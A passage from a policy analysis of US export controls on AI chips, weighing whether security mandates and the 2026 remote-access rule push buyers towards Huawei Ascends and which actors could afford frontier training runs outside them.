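Hoffner's argument is strong on market share and weaker on lost sales. As he admits, the American share might have been higher still without the rules, and the losses companies reported may be real even though they had an interest in reporting them. But the claim of permanent damage looks wrong in hindsight. William Reinsch, then head of a business group that lobbied against the controls, described the damage as "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), two years before the share reached its peak.

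The inequality fits this history quite well. European manufacturers could already build good satellites, so the penalty for leaving American suppliers, k, was probably small. Customers who wanted a Chinese launch faced near-certain denial, so q was close to 1. Those customers should have switched, and some did. Hoffner says China was the main market for ITAR-free satellites. Customers with no interest in Chinese rockets had much less reason to leave, and *The Space Review* estimates, based on talks with satellite executives, that American makers lost only three to six contracts outside China in the years after 1999.

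The penalty is several times higher for chips than for satellites, and a location check puts far fewer lawful buyers at risk of denial than the satellite rules did.

### Do mandates push buyers towards Huawei?

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman who voted for the 1998 satellite rules, now thinks Congress is about to repeat that mistake. Those rules took nearly 15 years to undo because Congress had written them into law. In Townhall, he argues that the Chip Security Act and the two related bills would add cost and uncertainty for customers, who may then "bypass the United States altogether". He says a country that builds its data centres on Chinese chips will also adopt Chinese software and services, and will be hard to win back. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

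The shipment figure is probably about right, since it fits the estimate of 1.5 million for the whole year, but it is weak evidence for his argument. Huawei sold those chips in China, where Washington has banned the best American chips and Beijing has discouraged the others. Its growth shows that customers turn to Huawei when they can't get Nvidia chips. A customer in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur who has to run a free monitoring program is in a different position, and there is little sign so far of such customers choosing Ascends.

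McGuire, by contrast, argues that Huawei is falling further behind and can't make enough chips for China, so it is no real alternative for anyone else. In December 2025 he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips. The 35,000 Nvidia GB300s that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had about half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

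McGuire's side has the stronger argument for the next two years, mainly because Ascend supply is limited. Foreign customers who switched to Ascends in 2027 would compete with DeepSeek and China Telecom for chips that Huawei can't make fast enough. Their orders would raise the price, and therefore the penalty, without adding many chips to the world's total.

Tiahrt's concern about lock-in is stronger over a longer period. Higher prices give Huawei more money to spend on chips and software, and each large customer helps find faults in both. The penalty could then fall just as supply improves. Both sides could be right, since a mandate that drives away almost nobody in 2027 might drive away more people in 2030. Commerce could also start to require the draft Act's stronger security mechanisms as late as 2030, which would raise the cost of staying on covered chips at about the time Huawei hopes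 to have many more of its own to sell.

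## Who could absorb the penalty, and who could not?

For the next two years, probably only Chinese organisations could train a frontier model on chips outside US mandates, and even the richest of them would struggle to get enough chips. American and Gulf companies have the money, but US authorities could punish them for using Ascend chips, and Huawei has few to sell abroad. Most sanctioned states, small firms and criminal groups couldn't pay for a frontier training run on any chip.

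To finish a training run the size of Grok 4's on Ascend 950DTs in 90 days, an organisation would need about $1.4 billion, access to around 280,000 chips at once, engineers who can tune training software for them, and roughly 520 megawatts of power. It would also have to accept the risk that the US government would act against it for using Huawei's chips. Two American measures, one aimed at rented Nvidia chips and the other at Ascends, strongly affect which organisations can meet these requirements.

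### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally use a Malaysian data centre to rent Nvidia chips it was not allowed to buy. On 16 November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice in a rule that took effect three days later.

A supplier now needs a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the site gives companies from China and similar countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, and the rule adds up the TPP of all the chips those customers can use. An H100's TPP is about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FP8 operations, less than 1% of Grok 4's training run.

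The restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), these countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others.

Several provisions block the obvious ways round the limit. A company can't avoid it by splitting its rented chips among linked data centres, because the rule counts them together. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's account of the rule, says the rule also covers a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a Chinese company. If a data centre can't or won't say who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Chips already installed abroad can need a licence too. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator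 must ask BIS before it starts renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, even though the hardware never moves.

The main exemption is for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the limit has 90 days to get a licence. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* gives the deadline as 17 February 2027, citing guidance BIS published on 1 December. BIS will judge each request individually, so some Chinese tenants may stay.

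The rule could be weaker than it looks. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over such rentals. Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's alert, therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule.

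Enforcement is also in doubt, because BIS has to enforce a rule that it said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, calls the rule a landmark but says Commerce may not use it. It adds that the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent in Virginia. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, quotes industry insiders who said that Chinese companies were already looking at American and European data centres, using local entities with no obvious link to China. They expected such deals to be risky and large clusters to be hard to find.

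### Why Chinese laboratories now need more Ascends

Chinese companies would lose a lot of computing power if BIS enforced the rule, though estimates differ. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, told The Straits Times (*Jensen Huang is back*) that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a fifth of the total, or a third (about 1.2 million H100-equivalents) if it counts only chips in clusters big enough to train the best models. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the overseas total to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

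Huawei can't make enough chips this year to replace a million H100s. Matching them in FP8 would take about 2.2 million Ascend 950DTs, nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate of this year's output.

The rule also lowers the cost penalty for Chinese laboratories that use Ascends, because it removes a cheaper alternative. Without the rule, a data centre in Malaysia could buy Blackwells at ordinary prices and rent them to a Chinese tenant, who would face a penalty factor of perhaps 5 for moving to Ascends. Under the rule, the tenant has to compare Ascends with smuggled Blackwells or scarce H200s, and the penalty factor is only 1.3 to 1.7.

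Other Chinese chips will not fill much of the gap, because the same rule makes them harder to manufacture. Some Chinese designers had their chips made by TSMC or Samsung, which could certify for themselves that a chip needed no licence. BIS has limited this self-certification. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report from 2 December, says TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and is steering the designers towards processes more than a decade old. They will now compete with Huawei for space at SMIC, which is running at 98% of capacity.

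### Using an Ascend may break US law

BIS also claims power over Huawei's chips themselves in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (May 2025). General Prohibition 10 is a long-standing export rule that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, store, move or service an item if they know that someone has broken US export law in connection with it.

American law covers many chips made abroad because the designers used American software or the factories used machines based on American technology. A Chinese company therefore probably needed a US licence to send an advanced chip design to the factory, and the factory another to send back the finished chips. BIS thinks it very likely that nobody had those licences, so anyone who uses such a chip, in any country, may be breaking General Prohibition 10. The penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges (the right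 to receive goods that American export law controls).

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it applies to any Chinese chip advanced enough for the main export class for AI chips, which starts at a TPP of 4,800. The 950DT has a TPP of about 6,900 at the speed Huawei sells it at, so the guidance almost certainly covers it. BIS exempts only people who obtain a chip to test what it can do.

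BIS tells prospective buyers to check with the supplier that the licences exist. Ascend chips will nearly always lack them because Huawei is on a US blacklist, and a buyer who has asked can no longer claim ignorance. The law firm Freshfields compared the guidance to a formal notice served on the whole industry. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, concluded that it effectively bans both Americans and foreigners from using, selling, financing or servicing these chips.

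A lower price does little to offset this kind of threat. Suppose a Gulf company would lose $5 billion in future profit if it were cut off from Nvidia chips, and sees a one-in-ten chance of that if it trains on Ascends (both numbers are invented). Its expected loss is $500 million, about twice what a Grok-sized run costs on Blackwells, so it should refuse Ascends even if Huawei gave them away.

The threat, however, deters only those with something to lose in the United States. Chinese companies publish papers about their Ascend clusters without apparent concern. The guidance is BIS's reading of an existing rule, full of words like "likely" and "may", and no court seems to have tested it on an ordinary foreign user.

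### Huawei's export policy

Huawei isn't trying hard to sell Ascends abroad. At its September 2026 conference, Eric Xu, the company's rotating chairman, told a journalist that Huawei couldn't even satisfy demand in China and had no plans for a full international launch of its newest system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, according to the transcript Media OutReach Newswire distributed for Huawei. He added that several countries, which he did not name, had "very strong demand" and that Huawei was running tests there and supplying "quite limited" volumes.

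Huawei has an interest in appearing sold out, but other evidence supports Xu. Buyers as important as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the newest chips. The small deliveries also show that the American guidance has not deterred every foreign customer.

If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 output (an invented share), foreign buyers would get 75,000 chips, most of them probably older or weaker than the 950DT. Even if a single country received all of them and they ran as fast as the cheaper 950PR, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than a year.

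Huawei's policy could change quickly if supply caught up with Chinese demand, or if Beijing decided that foreign customers were worth more than domestic ones. Neither looks likely before 2028, given the memory shortage.

### Chinese state firms and telecom operators

China Mobile and China Telecom come closest to passing all five tests. China Mobile plans to spend 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, on computing in 2027. One training run of Grok 4's size on Ascend chips would cost a tenth of that budget, but the full cluster would cost more than all of it.

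The two operators' latest tenders, together worth up to 37.5 billion yuan, cover about 62,000 chips. If these were all 950DTs in one place, they could finish such a run in about 13 months. But the operators buy chips mainly to rent them out, and they spread them around the country, which makes it hard to train one model on them. In *China's AI compute centers*, the consultancy Sinolytics counts more than 30 Chinese cities with AI computing centres under development, led by technology firms and state-owned enterprises. Beijing encourages this construction with subsidies and wants capacity to run moderately ahead of demand.

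Even the big sites are small by American standards. Huawei has installed many of its 950s at a data centre in Horinger County, Inner Mongolia. The Wall Street Journal, citing Epoch AI, put the site's computing power at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States.

China Telecom's own AI laboratory has engineers who have pre-trained a large model on 8,192 Ascends, though they would face new problems at 30 times that size. Power is not a problem for the operators, and American penalties matter little to companies that already have almost no business in the United States. But the operators can't get several hundred thousand 950DTs delivered in 2027.

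### Chinese technology companies and laboratories

China's largest technology companies could afford a frontier run on Ascends. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expected Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance to spend about $102 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, against $764 billion for five American companies. A $1.4 billion run would take a little over 1% of the Chinese total, and the cluster would take about a fifth. Alibaba alone spent 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) on capital projects between July and September, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

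According to Reuters' sources, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Fifteen billion yuan would buy roughly 31,000 Ascend 950DTs with their servers and networks, and a training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than two years on them. The sources say Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving money away from Nvidia, partly to chips of their own design.

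Yet the same sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow, and Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Companies short of computing power would not normally cut their budgets for it. Some of the cut may reflect uncertainty about how strictly Washington will apply the rule, but the simplest explanation is that they can't find enough chips to buy.

The cost would start to matter if the four companies tried to replace everything they rent. Matching a million H100s would take 2.2 million 950DTs, which would cost about $150 billion at September's prices, 1.5 times what the companies are spending this year.

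The independent laboratories vary a lot in how well they could absorb the penalty. DeepSeek is in the best position, with 160,000 chips planned for one site and more experience on Ascend than anyone except Huawei. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal in November that it had been training V5 on Ascends; earlier reports had described only a plan to do so. It has already had to move computing power from customers to training, so since mid-November it has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read.

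Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, depends heavily on overseas data centres. A person familiar with its operations said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all access to them. Zhipu, which also has a large domestic data centre, may delay its next flagship model from November to early 2027 or later. Some of these delays began before the rule, and American companies' efforts to stop Chinese laboratories from training on the outputs of American models may explain part of them.

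Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from their larger rivals. They also have much less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. Wang considers Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, at $8 million, too expensive for smaller developers. That price may be too low, since 384 chips would cost about $19 million at the price China Mobile seems to have paid per chip.

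### American and allied laboratories

The extra cost would not stop an American laboratory from training on Ascends. Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, put this year's spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion. The extra $1.2 billion for a Grok-sized run on Ascends is less than 0.2% of that.

An American laboratory has almost no reason to switch to Ascends, and it could be prosecuted for using them, even abroad. It can avoid location checks by training at home, because the draft Chip Security Act exempts covered chips inside the United States. Few of its engineers would have used Huawei's software, though they could learn it.

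Laboratories in Europe, Japan and other allied countries are in much the same position. The remote-access rule requires allied data centres to check their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the same advice to companies that finance the data centres. A German or Japanese company can still buy Nvidia chips for its own models. Allied governments could in principle shelter a company from American penalties, but its hardware suppliers and many of its customers would still be American.

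### The Gulf and South-East Asia

Companies in these regions have the most realistic choice between the two kinds of chip, and the November rule has made chips covered by US mandates harder to get. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that smugglers will move the chips to other countries. Holland & Knight adds that sales to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include the other Gulf monarchies.

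These requirements raise the chance that a lawful buyer gets no Nvidia chips, which is the main reason to accept the penalty. But at the central estimate of the penalty, accepting it is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds about half, even for a model worth ten times its training cost.

A company that is refused a licence also has the easier option of renting chips. In the four South-East Asian countries, buyers with headquarters in the United States need no licence as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. A Malaysian developer whose application failed could therefore rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia from an American cloud company, and the rule would allow this unless the developer was working for a Chinese firm.

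Data-centre owners have more to complain about than developers do. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian site that was to serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-East Asia. An owner who had built for Chinese tenants might consider filling the empty halls with Ascends instead. But Huawei would have to divert the chips from customers in China, and the owner would risk US enforcement under the 2025 guidance.

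Governments in the region also have reason to be cautious, because Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists import restrictions and new licence rules among the possible responses. Malaysia seems to be co-operating. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

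The Gulf states have the money and electricity for a large Ascend cluster, but few engineers who have trained a frontier-sized model on any chip. South-East Asian developers have the same shortage of engineers and would also struggle to get funding and grid connections. Both gain more from staying on good terms with Nvidia than from anything Huawei can currently deliver.

### Russia and other sanctioned states

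Russia is the clearest case of a country with little left to lose under American law. It can't legally buy Nvidia's AI chips, and the remote-access rule now limits what its companies can rent. It also has cheap power and companies, such as Sber and Yandex, that have trained their own language models.

Russia's government could probably find $1.4 billion for a training run. The $20 billion cluster would be harder to fund, at close to 1% of the country's annual output during an expensive war. Supply is the bigger obstacle, because Russia depends on Huawei's willingness to sell, and Huawei would have to divert the chips from Chinese laboratories that Beijing wants to succeed. Russia may be one of the countries receiving the limited volumes Xu mentioned, but there is no public evidence either way.

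Iran, North Korea and most other embargoed countries are too poor to train a frontier model. For them, and probably for Russia, downloading a Chinese model makes more sense. Most Chinese laboratories publish their best models for free, and 80,000 Hours estimates that these are about six and a half months behind the American ones. A state that wants a capable model for hacking or propaganda can adapt one on a few hundred chips, and controls on training hardware would do little to prevent this.

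### Small firms and criminal groups

Small organisations can't afford frontier runs, so the question is whether they would move small runs to chips the mandates don't cover. The table scales down the central estimate for the Grok-sized run and leaves out the cost of extra engineers.

| Size of run (operations) | Ascend 950DTs for 90 days | Cost on Ascend | Blackwells for 90 days | Cost on Blackwell |
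|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 560 | $2.8 million | 86 | $0.5 million |
| 10^25 | 5,600 | $28 million | 860 | $5 million |
| 5 × 10^26 | 280,000 | $1.4 billion | 43,000 | $256 million |

A smaller training run doesn't reduce what a firm pays its engineers. If a firm needed ten extra engineers for a year to get its software working on Ascends, at $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million. The smallest run in the table would then cost about $5.8 million on Ascends, a penalty of 11. Libraries like those DeepSeek released in September should reduce the engineering cost, but only for firms whose models resemble DeepSeek's.

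A small firm also faces fewer restrictions. Eighty-six Blackwells are well under the remote-access limit, so even a Chinese start-up could rent that many in Singapore without a licence, provided the data centre's other Chinese customers were small too.

Criminal groups do not care about export law, but they have the same trouble with money and engineers. The cards alone for an eight-chip 950DT server would cost at least $300,000, and the server would be useful for running a model but not for training a frontier one. A criminal group is more likely to adapt a downloaded model or use a stolen cloud account than to build a cluster from Huawei parts.

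### Money, supply or law?

| Actor | Money | Access to Ascends | Engineers | Power | What US law can still take away | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state operators | Enough for a run, less than a full cluster a year | Good, but rationed | Tested on 8,192 chips | Ample | Little | Supply |
| Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance | Enough | Rationed | Strong | Ample | Rented Nvidia chips, foreign chip factories | Supply |
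| DeepSeek | Probably enough | Best of any developer | Strongest on Ascend | Ample | Its remaining Nvidia supply | Supply |
| Moonshot, MiniMax | Doubtful | Poor | Strong | Mostly rented | Rented Nvidia chips | Money and supply |
| American and allied laboratories | Ample in the US, uneven elsewhere | Almost none | Strong, but new to Ascend | Tight | Nearly everything | Law |
| Gulf states | Ample | Small test volumes at most | Few | Ample | Nvidia supply | Law |
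| South-East Asian firms | Limited | Small test volumes at most | Few | Tight in places | Nvidia supply, US trade | Law |
| Russia | Strained | Unknown, probably small | Some | Ample | Little | Supply |
| Other embargoed states | Too little | Almost none | Few | Varies | Little | Money |
| Small firms and criminal groups | Too little | A few servers | Few | Not needed | Varies | Money |

The entries for engineers and for Russia are the least certain. Several actors would also face a second limit if the main one were removed. For example, if BIS withdrew its guidance, a Gulf company could legally use Ascends but still couldn't get 280,000 of them.

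A higher cost penalty deters few of the organisations that could otherwise train a frontier model. Those that depend on American suppliers already have a legal reason to avoid Ascends, and the big Chinese buyers would buy more than Huawei can make, even at September's prices.
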